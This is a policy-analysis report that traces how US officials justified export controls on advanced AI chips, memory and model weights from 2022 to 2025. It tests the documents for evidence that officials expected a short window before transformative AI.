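Still, the speech doesn't fully explain why a lead of two generations was no longer enough, since chips were already foundational under the sliding scale. A belief that AI was about to become much more powerful would explain the change, and some officials have spoken since leaving office about what they expected. But so would a simpler belief that China had become a more dangerous competitor. In the speech, Sullivan described a rival determined to overtake the United States and willing to spend almost without limit.

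### How officials explained the rule afterwards

At the October 13 briefing, Kendler, who signed the rule, repeated Sullivan's argument and said that the largest possible lead was what the new measures "seek to accomplish." But BIS hadn't mentioned an American lead in the preamble it made public six days earlier.

She said AI clearly illustrated the concerns behind the rule. She quoted the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a panel set up by Congress, which had called AI the quintessential dual-use technology. The commission held that a machine that can perceive, evaluate and act faster and more accurately than a person gives an advantage in any field. It did not attach a date to this very broad claim. Kendler gave the same examples as the preamble and added disinformation campaigns. She said that AI could serve these purposes, but did not say that China was already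 using it for them. When asked which AI parameters BIS had considered, she replied that the controls depended on the technical parameters of the chips and not on a definition of AI.

At an event on October 27, Estevez called the rule "business as usual" and said it was purely about national security, not the economic destruction of China. But ArentFox Schiff's *US Drops New Export Controls* (2022) had predicted that the rule would damage China's semiconductor, advanced computing and supercomputer industries, and called this "clearly the point." Jon Bateman, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, asked Estevez whether BIS had weighed the harm to China's economy, which might exceed the harm to its military. Estevez answered that it could be a consideration but that national security would override it. He added that the rule covered only the highest-end chips and that he had no problem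 with China making chips for airbags.

Estevez's later answers were less strictly about the military. Asked whether the controls would push China to make its own chips, he said the United States was no longer trying to stay two generations ahead and was "now just trying to keep ahead." Paul Scharre of CNAS asked whether the chip limits would rise as technology advanced. Estevez called the limit a floor and said he expected to stay on it, according to CNAS. These answers follow Sullivan's policy. They are consistent with Estevez's claim about national security only if national security includes technological leadership, as it did for Sullivan.

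Estevez also said that a change in China's behavior would end his review of controls on the country. When a reporter asked what that meant, he mentioned threats to China's neighbors, the use of Western technology to violate human rights, theft of intellectual property and economic coercion. He didn't mention any level of AI capability that China might reach, or any date after which the controls would have served their purpose.

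### Grading the documents

| Date (2022) | Document | Type of reason | Closest approach to a forecast about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 16 | Sullivan's speech | Mainly 2, some 1 | Computing will be especially important "over the coming decade" |
| October 7 | Preamble by BIS | 1 | China intends to lead the world in AI by 2030 |
| October 7 | Press release by BIS | 1, with a trace of 2 | The same Chinese ambition |
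| October 13 | Briefing by Kendler | 1 and 2 | AI gives an advantage in any field |
| October 27 | Estevez at CNAS | 1 and 2 | BIS will probably control more technologies, perhaps including AI software |

The second type of reason appears faintly in the press release, in Kendler's remark that American technological leadership "is about values as well as innovation." Estevez gave only the first type in his statement there, calling it his "north star" to keep sensitive technologies with military applications away from China's military, intelligence and security services.

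Sullivan might deserve a partial grade of 3, because he predicted "leap-ahead breakthroughs" and said advances in hardware, algorithms and data were leading to discoveries in almost every scientific field. But officials who rely on continuing AI progress usually use it to argue that BIS must keep revising its limits, whereas Estevez's fixed floor would keep the limit the same while chips improved.

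The best test for the fourth type is Estevez's explanation of the timing. BIS had cited urgency when it skipped the section 1758 process, and Estevez said that it had moved when it did for national security reasons. The moderator then asked why it hadn't given the Dutch and Japanese governments longer to agree to similar controls. Estevez said that the timing "just worked out, frankly." He explained that the rule was very complex, that BIS had finished it, and that acting alone would show the allies that the United States was willing to bear some of the cost. He didn't argue that every month of Chinese purchases would shorten the American lead when it mattered most, which would have been an obvious reply for an official who believed in a closing window.

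## How did the reasons change in October 2023 and December 2024?

BIS first named large AI models among its reasons for the controls in October 2023, less than a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In December 2024 it added that these models had improved strikingly and could help people without expertise make dangerous weapons. Both times it kept most of its military reasons from 2022 and did not say when it expected AI to become decisive.

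The October 2023 package included one rule on chips and another on chipmaking equipment. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) tightened the equipment controls again and added controls on memory.

### What BIS kept and what it rewrote

| Subject | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
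| Military decisions, planning and logistics | China uses advanced computing to improve them | AI models can improve them | Large models can condense information for use on the battlefield |
| Radar, signals intelligence and electronic warfare | China uses advanced computing for them | AI can serve them | "Advanced military and intelligence applications" |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Supercomputers run the design calculations | AI models can also improve design and use | Models may also help non-experts develop such weapons |
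| Surveillance | China tracks its citizens with AI | Kept | Kept, with face and voice recognition used on minorities and dissidents |
| China's stated goal | To lead the world in AI by 2030 | To surpass the US military, with no year | To have a world-class military by 2049 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept its 2022 list of military uses almost word for word in 2023, but changed what the list described. In 2022, BIS said China was using advanced computers for these purposes. The 2023 equipment rule presented them as uses that AI makes possible (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). In reply to a comment on the chip rule, BIS still said that its 2022 reasons had included China's actual use of advanced computers for military planning and jamming. But its new passages mostly describe what AI "can" do, which an agency can write without evidence that any Chinese unit has done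 it.

BIS made a similar change in its announcements. In 2022 it said that it wanted to restrict China's access to high-end chips "used in military applications", according to the law firm Thompson Hine's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). A year later, BIS called the chips "critical for military advantage" in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). The newer wording can cover chips that no army uses yet, if they are critical to a future advantage.

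Large AI models first appeared as a reason in the introduction to the 2023 chip rule. BIS wrote that advanced models, trained on advanced chips, could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance tools, and that China wanted such models in order to overtake the US military. It also called "large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern" particularly problematic. Developers train foundation models on very broad data and can then adapt them to many tasks. "Dual-use" means that a model has both civilian and military uses.

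In the same preamble, BIS said that frontier models, the most advanced of these, had the greatest potential for advanced warfare. Its examples included unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons, and cyberattacks. These examples don't all fit the claim. A large general model might help with a cyberattack, but engineers usually build target recognition and guidance from small specialized models that can run inside a vehicle or missile.

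In all these passages from 2023, the models matter because China's military or security services could use them. The December 2024 preamble goes beyond this. BIS wrote that large models had "shown striking performance improvements" and might alter the nature of warfare because they can quickly condense a mass of information into a few usable points. It warned separately that the models could spread dangerous capabilities by making it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also mentioned tools with increasing autonomy.

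The danger from non-experts does not depend on the Chinese military, since someone who gets help with a pathogen from an AI model could live anywhere and work for nobody. BIS did not explain how withholding memory and equipment from China would reduce this risk. It may have feared that Chinese developers would publish capable models that anyone could use, but that argument applies equally to models from other countries, including American ones.

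### From link speed to performance density

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it had both high computing power and a fast link to other chips. Chip designers could therefore avoid the control by slowing the link. Nvidia did this with the A800, which had the same computing power as the A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. Buyers who trained models on A800s lost some time to slower communication between chips.

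In 2023 BIS wrote, without naming any products, that it had learned of chips the 2022 control didn't cover that offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". In response, it dropped its test of how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips and kept the limit of 4,800 on computing power, which it now measured by total processing performance (TPP).

BIS added the performance density test to stop buyers from getting the same total computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. For example, a chip of 811 square millimeters with a TPP of 4,800 has a density of 4,800 ÷ 811, or about 5.92. If the designer replaces it with three chips of 270 square millimeters, each with a TPP of 1,600, none of them reaches 4,800. But each still has a density of about 5.92, which is enough to require a license at that TPP. To get below the density limit, the designer has to spread the same computing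 power over more silicon, which costs more.

BIS also created a lower tier for weaker chips that, in its words, a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems. This tier included two groups:

- chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

An exporter could notify BIS of a planned shipment of these chips to China, and the government would decide within 25 days whether the sale needed a license. The same procedure applied to gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The entry did not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 that were not designed or marketed for data centers.

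These changes suggest that BIS was concerned with how much computing power a buyer could assemble for AI. It introduced the new thresholds under a heading about ensuring control of chips "for AI training", and it asked the public to help identify chips that would not raise concerns about training large systems. A missile carries only a few chips, so limiting bulk purchases of cheap computing power does little to keep AI out of missiles. Supercomputers for weapons design need many chips, but BIS already had a separate control on those supercomputers. The lighter treatment of gaming cards, which a military engineer could use to process radar signals, also suggests that BIS was concerned with large-scale computing for AI.

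Other changes in 2023 dealt with evasion and would have made sense under any of the official reasons. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, and it extended the license requirement to more countries and to Chinese-owned companies almost everywhere. It also added two Chinese developers of advanced computing chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, so factories that make chips for these companies would need a license to deliver the chips.

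### Why BIS added memory in December 2024

AI processors need stacks of high-bandwidth memory because they process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it. BIS called this gap the memory bottleneck.

The memory bottleneck is easiest to see in inference, the running of a model after training. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes and a processor's memory supplies 3,500 gigabytes a second, the processor can produce at most 50 pieces of text a second for a single user, because it has to read nearly all the weights for each piece. Making the processor's arithmetic ten times faster would not raise that limit. Serving many users at once eases it, because one reading of the weights can serve all of them, but the processor has to keep extra data in memory for each user.

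In 2023 BIS justified its chip thresholds on the basis of AI training. In December 2024 it called high-bandwidth memory "critical to both AI training and inference at scale", which made running models part of the official reason. BIS also changed its definition of advanced memory chips, partly because the old one, based on the size of a chip's smallest features, missed high-bandwidth memory. The new definition is based on how densely a chip or stack stores data, and it let BIS also restrict equipment for factories that make high-bandwidth memory.

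But BIS had a narrower purpose for controlling this memory. China's own AI chips relied on imported stacks, and BIS wrote that it wanted to "slow PRC attempts to indigenize advanced AI chip production". Even if Chinese factories can make enough processors, they need memory to put beside them to make competitive AI chips, so the memory supply limits how many China can produce.

BIS controlled memory stacks with a bandwidth density of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter, so a stack of 110 square millimeters was covered if its bandwidth exceeded 220 gigabytes a second. According to BIS, every stack then in production exceeded the threshold. As with processors, BIS measured density so that designers couldn't avoid the control by using more, smaller stacks. To cut off Chinese chipmakers without disrupting foreign companies' supply chains, BIS controlled only separate stacks and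 let American and allied companies send less advanced stacks to packaging plants in China, as long as a US or allied company owned and ran the plant and the sender tracked every stack.

Once a manufacturer had built the memory into a finished AI chip, only the chip thresholds applied, and these did not limit memory speed. Nvidia was then selling Chinese customers the H20, which it had designed to fit under the 2023 limits. The H20's TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, and its density of about 2.9 was below 3.2, but its memory was faster than the H100's, so it was weak for training and rather good for inference. BIS would probably have closed this gap if it had mainly wanted to limit how much AI China could run. It had less reason to do so if its main concerns were training and Chinese chip factories.

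### What officials said at the releases

The officials' statements on the 2023 rules contained less about AI than the preambles did. In the press release, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the updates kept a "clear focus on military applications" and confronted the threat from military-civil fusion. Estevez, who still ran BIS, also cited military-civil fusion, along with China's military modernization, and said BIS would keep assessing "the security environment and technology landscape".

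Only Kendler, the assistant secretary, spoke about AI directly. She called AI and advanced computing force multipliers that could be used for humanitarian purposes, but also for repression and to threaten global security, and promised to "hone these controls as technology evolves". None of the three mentioned frontier models or how far ahead the United States should be. This omission is some evidence that they didn't see large AI models as the main argument for the rules, though they may have found military-civil fusion easier to explain in two sentences.

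When the department released the December 2024 rules, Raimondo described them as the culmination of a targeted effort with allies to impair China's ability to produce advanced technologies for itself. Her description is closer to the stated purpose of the memory control than to the warnings about AI models in the same preamble.

### A new aim or better vocabulary?

The changes in wording may mean that officials came to see AI capability as the main danger after ChatGPT, or that they had been worried about the same thing since 2022 and had found better words for it.

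There is a strong case that the 2023 reasons expressed the same concerns in better vocabulary. BIS presented the chip rule as a way to achieve "the policy objectives identified in the October 7 IFR", meaning the 2022 interim final rule. The 2022 thresholds already targeted chips suited to training AI, and BIS kept the main one. Chip designers had found a way around the interconnect test, which is enough to explain the new thresholds without any change in what officials believed about AI. The term "frontier model" only became common in policy debates during 2023, so BIS could hardly have used it in October 2022.

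BIS's replies to commenters in the chip rule also suggest continuity. One commenter pointed out that China's military systems mostly use older chips, which the controls barely affect, and said that China could probably make advanced chips for AI if it needed them, though more slowly and at greater cost. BIS conceded that some weapons may not need the best chips, but answered that advanced ones were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons, the same examples it gave in 2022. It didn't mention large models, although this was an obvious place to do so if they had become its main concern. It also didn't argue that slowing China down was worthwhile in itself.

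In December 2024, BIS explained the memory control as a way to slow China's production of AI chips, an aim it had not stated a year earlier. The preamble also described a danger from non-experts using AI models, a kind of harm and perpetrator with no equivalent in the 2022 text. These additions suggest that BIS's reasons changed as well as its wording.

Some of the December wording nevertheless came from elsewhere in the government. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed two weeks after BIS released the 2023 rules, defined dual-use foundation models partly by whether they could make it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction or enable powerful offensive cyber operations. BIS used nearly the same phrases in December 2024. By then the president had also signed a national security memorandum on AI, and a drafter could have taken standard language from such documents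 without BIS having formed its own view of the models.

The December preamble also helps explain Estevez's 2022 remark that the targeted chips were used in missile seekers. In it, BIS distinguished two effects of advanced manufacturing. It produces smaller chips, which make the next generation of autonomous weapons possible, and greater computing power in bulk, which makes supercomputers and advanced AI possible. Both effects were implicit in the 2022 rule, which controlled chips and equipment separately.

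In December 2024, BIS also gave a new reason that didn't rest on AI capability. It opened its background section with China's campaign for a self-sufficient chip industry, which Chinese state media had called the "main battlefield" of military-civil fusion. BIS argued that this industry was critical to China's goal of building a world-class military by 2049, and that ECRA therefore authorized the controls. Someone who expected little further progress in AI could accept this argument, because armed forces need good chips for many purposes besides AI.

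BIS was probably aiming at roughly the same hardware throughout, and its reasons changed mainly in 2024. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having influenced BIS, but doesn't prove that it did. BIS may have learned about large models from chatbots, intelligence reports or the companies that build them, and its stated reasons don't show which.

### How the two updates grade

Both 2023 rules rest mainly on military and surveillance use, the first of the five types of reason, though BIS's frequent use of "can" makes them less pure examples than the 2022 preamble. They also contain a little of the second type, general technological leadership. When a commenter praised the CHIPS Act, which subsidizes American chip factories, BIS replied that the most effective policy both restricts China's access to key technologies and promotes US and allied leadership.

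The third type, continuing rapid progress with no date, appears in BIS's answer to a commenter who had quoted Sullivan on the shift from a "sliding scale" to seeking the largest possible lead. BIS wrote that the 2022 controls "resulted from the speed of the technological advancements" that could serve sensitive national security activities. It had not given this reason in the 2022 preamble, so the answer may reflect its thinking in 2023 more than in 2022. BIS also said its technical limits might need revising over time. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023), a trade law firm, cited press reports that updates would come at least once a year.

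In 2023 a commenter gave BIS something closer to a forecast, writing that China would come under growing pressure to stay at the frontier of AI as AI became more important and chips made elsewhere pulled ahead of those available to Chinese developers. A gap that widens every year could support an argument about a limited window of time. BIS replied only that it acknowledged the comment, then discussed military-civil fusion and the surveillance of Uighurs.

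The reasons for the December 2024 rule are of the first and third types, with more of the third than in any earlier rule. BIS cited AI models' recent improvement and their "increasingly autonomous capabilities", both of which describe a trend. But the preamble would still justify the rule without its statements about where AI is heading, because China's chip industry would serve its military however AI develops.

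BIS came closest to the fourth type, a dated window, with its aim of slowing Chinese chip production. Slowing a rival only helps if time matters, but an official with a window in mind would say how long the delay should be and how the United States would use it. BIS said neither, and 2049 was still 25 years away.

The closest passage to the fifth type is BIS's statement that large models have the potential to alter the nature of warfare. AI that did so would count as transformative. But BIS did not say when this might happen or that it would require better models than those of 2024. As evidence, it cited the ability to summarize large amounts of information quickly, which chatbots already had.

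## What time window did the January 2025 diffusion rule assume?

In the diffusion rule, BIS limited how much AI computing power most countries could import from 2025 to 2027. It also wanted American companies to stay about a year ahead of those from friendly countries, so it set limits that would keep foreign data center companies that far behind the largest computing clusters. On a call with reporters the day before the release, an official put the American lead over China at 6 to 18 months. None of these figures is an estimate of when AGI would arrive.

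### Who needed a license

BIS started by requiring a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. It then waived or eased the requirement for most buyers, depending on where the chips would go and where the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters. In the regulatory text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), officials sorted foreign countries into three groups:

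- **Allies:** 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based there could buy chips for use within the group without a license, after certifying that they would not pass them on.
- **Embargoed countries:** Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial.
- **Middle group:** everyone else, about 120 countries according to PBS News' *White House holds news briefing as officials say Israel-Hamas ceasefire deal near*, which mentions Mexico, Portugal, Israel and Switzerland.

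The countries in the middle group had little in common apart from their export laws. The law firm alert Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the US government believed they had not yet adopted controls on advanced chips like those of the allies. So BIS limited sales to Switzerland mainly because chips might leak from there to China, a concern that applied however the Swiss themselves would use AI.

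### How many chips a country could buy

A buyer in the middle group could get chips in three ways:

1. It could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, counting all sellers together. At 15,832 TPP per chip, this is about 1,700 H100s.
2. For a larger order, the seller had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until licensed sales to that country reached 790 million TPP, its allocation for 2025 to 2027, and would refuse applications after that.
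3. A company that wanted to build large data centers could apply for a standing authorization, which came with security conditions.

Only the second route used up the country's allocation, which converts into H100s as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The Biden administration rounded this to 50,000 in the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). If a Portuguese telecoms company ordered 5,000 H100s for a data center in Lisbon, the order would use about 79 million TPP, a tenth of Portugal's allocation through the end of 2027. Because BIS counted computing power instead of chips, 25,000 units of a newer chip with twice the TPP of an H100 would have exhausted the allocation.

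A government could double its country's allocation by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security. The White House also said that the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to need no license, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

### Keeping the largest data centers at home

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a "universal" authorization, which let them build data centers in the middle group without a license for each shipment. They had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

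An American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s, for instance, would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use its full share. It could have installed more computing power in Portugal than the country's own allocation.

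BIS also barred authorized companies from training the most advanced models outside the allied group without permission, though they could still run models there for customers. It defined the most advanced models in the rule's separate controls on model weights.

The percentage limits didn't depend on any date. An authorized company could expand abroad as fast as it expanded at home, and the limits would have worked the same way in 2035 as in 2025. The limits determined where companies trained the best models, while the country allocations determined how much computing power other buyers could get.

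### A year behind the largest clusters

Companies based in the middle group could apply for a "national" authorization, and here BIS did include a forecast. It set a limit for each company in each country that rose every quarter until 2027. For the first quarter of each year it comes to:

| First quarter of | Limit per company and country (TPP) | Roughly, in H100s | Country allocation (H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
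| 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| 2026 | 1,899 million | 120,000 | 50,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 | 50,000 |

According to Gibson Dunn, BIS explained in the preamble that these limits were about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it believed developers would need to train the most advanced dual-use models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) also describes the limits as "one generation behind". *New AI export controls have leaked*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, had earlier reported the same gap in a draft of the rule, where BIS measured it against the largest clusters it expected anyone to build.

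If BIS applied the 12 months exactly, its limit for early 2026 matched the largest clusters of early 2025, at about 120,000 H100s. Its limit for early 2027 matched the largest clusters it expected in early 2026, at about 320,000. BIS would then have been planning for the largest clusters to grow almost threefold in a year. That forecast covers how much hardware companies would buy, which BIS could estimate partly from construction plans, but not what models trained on that hardware would be able to do.

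BIS kept the limit at 5,064 million TPP for all of 2027, so the gap would have widened that year if the largest clusters kept growing. BIS gave an ordinary explanation in its public questions and answers, though the flat limit could be read as a sign of a hidden deadline. It said it was providing a "three-year roadmap" to make the rules predictable for industry, while reducing the risks from the spread of the most advanced models and largest clusters "at any given time." It declined to set allocations for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. Under the rule, BIS and the State, Defense and Energy departments would review later allocations every year.

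The planning period ended in 2027, but BIS did not expect the controls to end then. Officials who believed the AI race would be over by 2027 might still have written a three-year schedule, but so might officials who couldn't predict the chip market in 2028.

Under the one-year gap, a company in the middle group could eventually build a cluster of any size, but about a year late. This resembles the "sliding scale" that Sullivan had rejected for China in 2022, except that BIS now applied it to friendly countries and with a gap of one generation instead of two. Such a delay is only useful if the newest models matter a great deal for about a year. The newest models might, for example, find software flaws that defenders need time to fix before others have equally capable models. That reason would apply to each new generation of models, and it doesn't require any particular year to be decisive.

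### What BIS wrote about AI's progress

In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described a decade of "striking performance improvements" in reasoning, coding and image recognition. It added that "performance improvements may continue" as developers increased the scale and efficiency of their models. BIS was less cautious in the next sentence, reporting that experts across the government had determined that, as models continued to improve, they "will enable malicious actors" to do things that pose profound risks to the United States.

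The risks BIS described were much the same as those in the December 2024 rule. It cited a 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a Department of Homeland Security report on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The evidence for this part of its reasoning was better than in 2022, when BIS cited no source for its claims about AI in command and logistics.

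The forecast in these passages is the third type, continuing progress with no date. It is also conditional, because BIS was describing what would happen if models kept improving. BIS took the same position in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). There Estevez said AI had progressed rapidly for a decade and "will only grow more powerful", and Sullivan spoke of a duty to "preserve and extend American AI leadership". Neither mentioned AGI, a deadline or the size of the lead.

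### What officials said on the launch call

Officials were more specific when they briefed reporters by telephone on Sunday, January 12. Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025) quotes a senior White House official as saying, "We're in a critical window right now, particularly vis-à-vis China." The official estimated that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and concluded that "every minute counts". Axios' *Commerce unveils global AI export controls* (2025) reports the same estimate and conclusion. Neither outlet names the official.

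This is an almost pure example of the fourth type of reason, a lead measured in months. But the official had a motive to stress urgency, because President Trump would take office eight days later and could suspend the rule. Axios reports that the official also warned against a freeze, saying China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up remote computing facilities in third countries. BIS had made a similar argument in 2023.

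The compliance schedule doesn't fit the claim that every minute counted. BIS gave exporters four months to comply, two-thirds of a six-month lead, and gave data centers a year to meet the main security standards. It had refused a six-month delay in 2023, but in the 2025 preamble it justified the new delay by citing ECRA's goals of transparent, predictable rules and American technological leadership. The existing ban on sales to China stayed in force during the delay, which therefore mattered mainly for smuggling, remote access and the location of new data centers.

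The estimate was uncertain even at the time, since its upper figure was three times its lower one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy*, published that month, says Chinese companies followed closely behind, "especially in model capabilities". TIME reports that an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised US officials who had believed China lagged. A lead near the low end would have made the rule more urgent, but it would also have suggested that the chip controls since 2022 had done less to hold China back.

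On the same call, Sullivan, still national security advisor, said many leading developers were projecting that AI would exceed human capabilities "in the very near future" in fields from physics to biology to electrical engineering, according to Defense One. This came closer to the fifth type of reason, that AGI or transformative AI is near, than anything officials had said in the documents for the earlier chip rules. An AI system better than people in all these fields would be transformative even if it couldn't do every other job.

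But Sullivan was reporting other people's forecasts. Developers were making such forecasts. For example, TIME quotes OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman as saying that month that AGI would probably arrive during the new president's term. An official can cite a forecast because he believes it, or because he thinks a government should prepare for it even if it is unlikely to come true. In the reported remarks, Sullivan didn't say which was his reason.

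Raimondo made a vaguer prediction. According to *Biden administration unveils new rules for AI chip, model exports* (2025), she told reporters that AI would become ubiquitous in business "over the coming years" and that security risks would grow as it became more powerful. She gave no time frame for the security risks.

### The October 2024 memorandum and speech

Officials had made a more cautious public case less than three months earlier. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed on October 24, 2024, directed agencies to keep the United States ahead in developing AI, use it for national security and work on international rules. Gibson Dunn quotes its aim of ensuring the "safety, security, and trustworthiness of American AI innovation writ large". The memorandum also tied recent progress in AI to very large concentrations of computing power, the resource that the diffusion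 rule later limited.

Sullivan introduced the memorandum the same day in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He acknowledged that opinions were divided about how fast AI would improve, and said the government had to prepare for a range of scenarios. His urgency was instead about how quickly American agencies adopted AI. If they were slow, he warned, the country could squander its lead even with the best models.

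The memorandum and the diffusion rule therefore addressed different ways the United States could lose its lead. The memorandum sought faster US adoption of existing AI, while the diffusion rule tried to keep others from building the next generation. The rule's aim depended more on a forecast, because keeping a foreign company from training a new model is pointless if it can do the same damage with an old one.

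Between October and January, Sullivan went from describing disagreement about AI's pace to reporting forecasts of superhuman science in the very near future. He may have become more convinced in those months, or he may have spoken differently on the call because he was defending an unpopular rule that his successors could easily drop.

### Stated, implied or added by others?

The best evidence that officials described a critical window is a remark, quoted by two outlets, from one unnamed speaker on the launch call. The press release, the fact sheet and BIS's questions and answers did not mention one. Nobody explained how long the window would last or why a lead during those months would have lasting effects.

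The rule's design implies a different window, based more on where companies would build data centers than on AI models. *Biden Administration Adopts Rules to Guide A.I.'s Global Spread* (Swanson, 2025) reports that Sullivan told reporters the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States or close allies, so that it "does not get offshored like chips and batteries". The *New York Times* article also describes governments, particularly in the Middle East, spending heavily to attract enormous data centers. The next few years mattered because moving the largest sites back after companies had built them abroad would have been slow and expensive.

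Jimmy Goodrich of RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government, defended the rule on these grounds, telling Swanson that it was "forward-looking" because it tried to preserve American and allied supply chains before they went to "the highest subsidy bidder." His argument involves a limited time window but no claim about AGI. It would still apply if AI turned out to be only as important as batteries, the comparison Sullivan made.

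The test from the beginning of the report gives a mixed result here. Without any forecast about AI, BIS could have justified the measures against smuggling and against Chinese companies renting chips abroad. The Washington Times (2025) quotes Sullivan saying that the rule would make both harder. That argument would also support some limits on the middle group, where chips might leak. It doesn't explain why a trustworthy company with strict security should stay a year behind, or why an American company should keep three-quarters of its computing power in allied countries. To justify those provisions, officials needed to believe that the most advanced models would become more important, but not that AGI was close.

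Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* later attributed a stronger rationale to both the 2023 chip rules and the diffusion rule. It says they came from a belief that delaying China's chip development for a few years would let American firms reach superintelligence first and give the United States a "permanent and decisive" advantage. BIS's 2023 documents contain no such argument. The 2025 launch call gives the claim some support, but the reported remarks don't mention a permanent advantage or a race to superintelligence. Sullivan's closest statement, made the following day and quoted by PBS News, was that the stakes would be "profound" if China determined the future of AI.

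Other analysts saw the rule as less of a break with the past. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast with Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, and Janet Egan called it "another consecutive move" that many people had expected after the controls of 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) took a middle position, describing the rule as an attempt to set terms for a market that would produce the world's most powerful technological systems "in the coming years". That description assumes rapid progress but gives no deadline.

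### The objections, and what officials replied

Nvidia called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" written in secret and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes." Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, argued that the rule would weaken the innovation that had kept the United States ahead in technology. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at the cloud computing provider Oracle, wrote that BIS was applying "draconian new regulations" to a largely unregulated commercial business without consulting the industry.

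The White House answered the complaint about secrecy by citing ten months of discussions with companies, members of Congress from both parties and foreign partners. Raimondo answered the complaint about scope by listing exceptions for gaming chips and for chips being sent for packaging or testing. The industry was divided. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told reporters the company was confident it could comply fully and still meet its foreign customers' needs. Microsoft could expect a universal authorization, so it had less to fear from limits on other companies.

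Congress was also split, though not along party lines. Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, who led the Senate Commerce Committee, had jointly warned the administration against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China, according to Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025). After the release, Cruz told reporters that the administration was trying to "jam President Trump". On the launch call, Raimondo responded to this kind of criticism by saying that BIS was allowing 120 days for comments and that she fully expected the next administration to make changes as a result.

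John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, had written to Commerce in support of the framework. Krishnamoorthi defended it to Semafor with the oldest argument for chip controls, that the Chinese Communist Party wanted the best chips for its military and for surveillance, including the persecution of Uyghurs. He didn't mention a time window or a US lead.

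Allied governments objected mostly to the list of 18. It included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members and left out Poland and Estonia, NATO members that border Russia. Semafor quoted one European official's reaction as "W.T.F." Harithas (2025), writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that frontline NATO members would feel bitterly slighted and that well-funded countries in the middle group would resent being deliberately kept a generation behind.

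The administration replied that these countries could negotiate. A government that signed an agreement would get twice the allocation, and its hospitals and universities could import small orders more quickly than before. This did not answer Harithas's point about the gap. Because BIS set the gap deliberately, even a Polish company with perfect security would have been limited to clusters about a year behind the largest.

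The economic objections are weaker if transformative AI is close. Suppose the rule pushes Brazil and Poland towards Chinese chips, but Chinese factories need five years to make enough good ones. If transformative AI arrives in the second year, American companies lose few customers before then. If AI instead improves steadily for 20 years, they may lose most of that market, while the benefit of a one-year lead stays small. Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS told Semafor that the rule would have no immediate effects but could put American companies at a "competitive disadvantage" over the medium and long term, which is when the costs would fall in this example.

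An official who believed strongly in a short window could have replied to Nvidia that a lead in 2026 was worth losing sales in 2030. In the remarks reported from the launch call, officials instead said the rule would also keep American companies ahead in world markets. The White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", an aim that would be worth pursuing for decades.

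## Why did the diffusion rule control model weights, and why at 10^26 operations?

Along with its chip limits, the diffusion rule created the first US export control on model weights. A new entry on the control list, 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. BIS chose that number to catch models that were about to appear, so this part of the rule depended on a forecast more heavily than any earlier chip control. BIS predicted that these models would help people build weapons and attack computer networks, abilities well short of AGI.

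### Why BIS wanted to control weights as well as chips

In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a model's design and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct. The weights are much harder to get because producing them takes thousands of advanced chips running for several months. Anyone who steals them gets the result of that computing without owning the chips.

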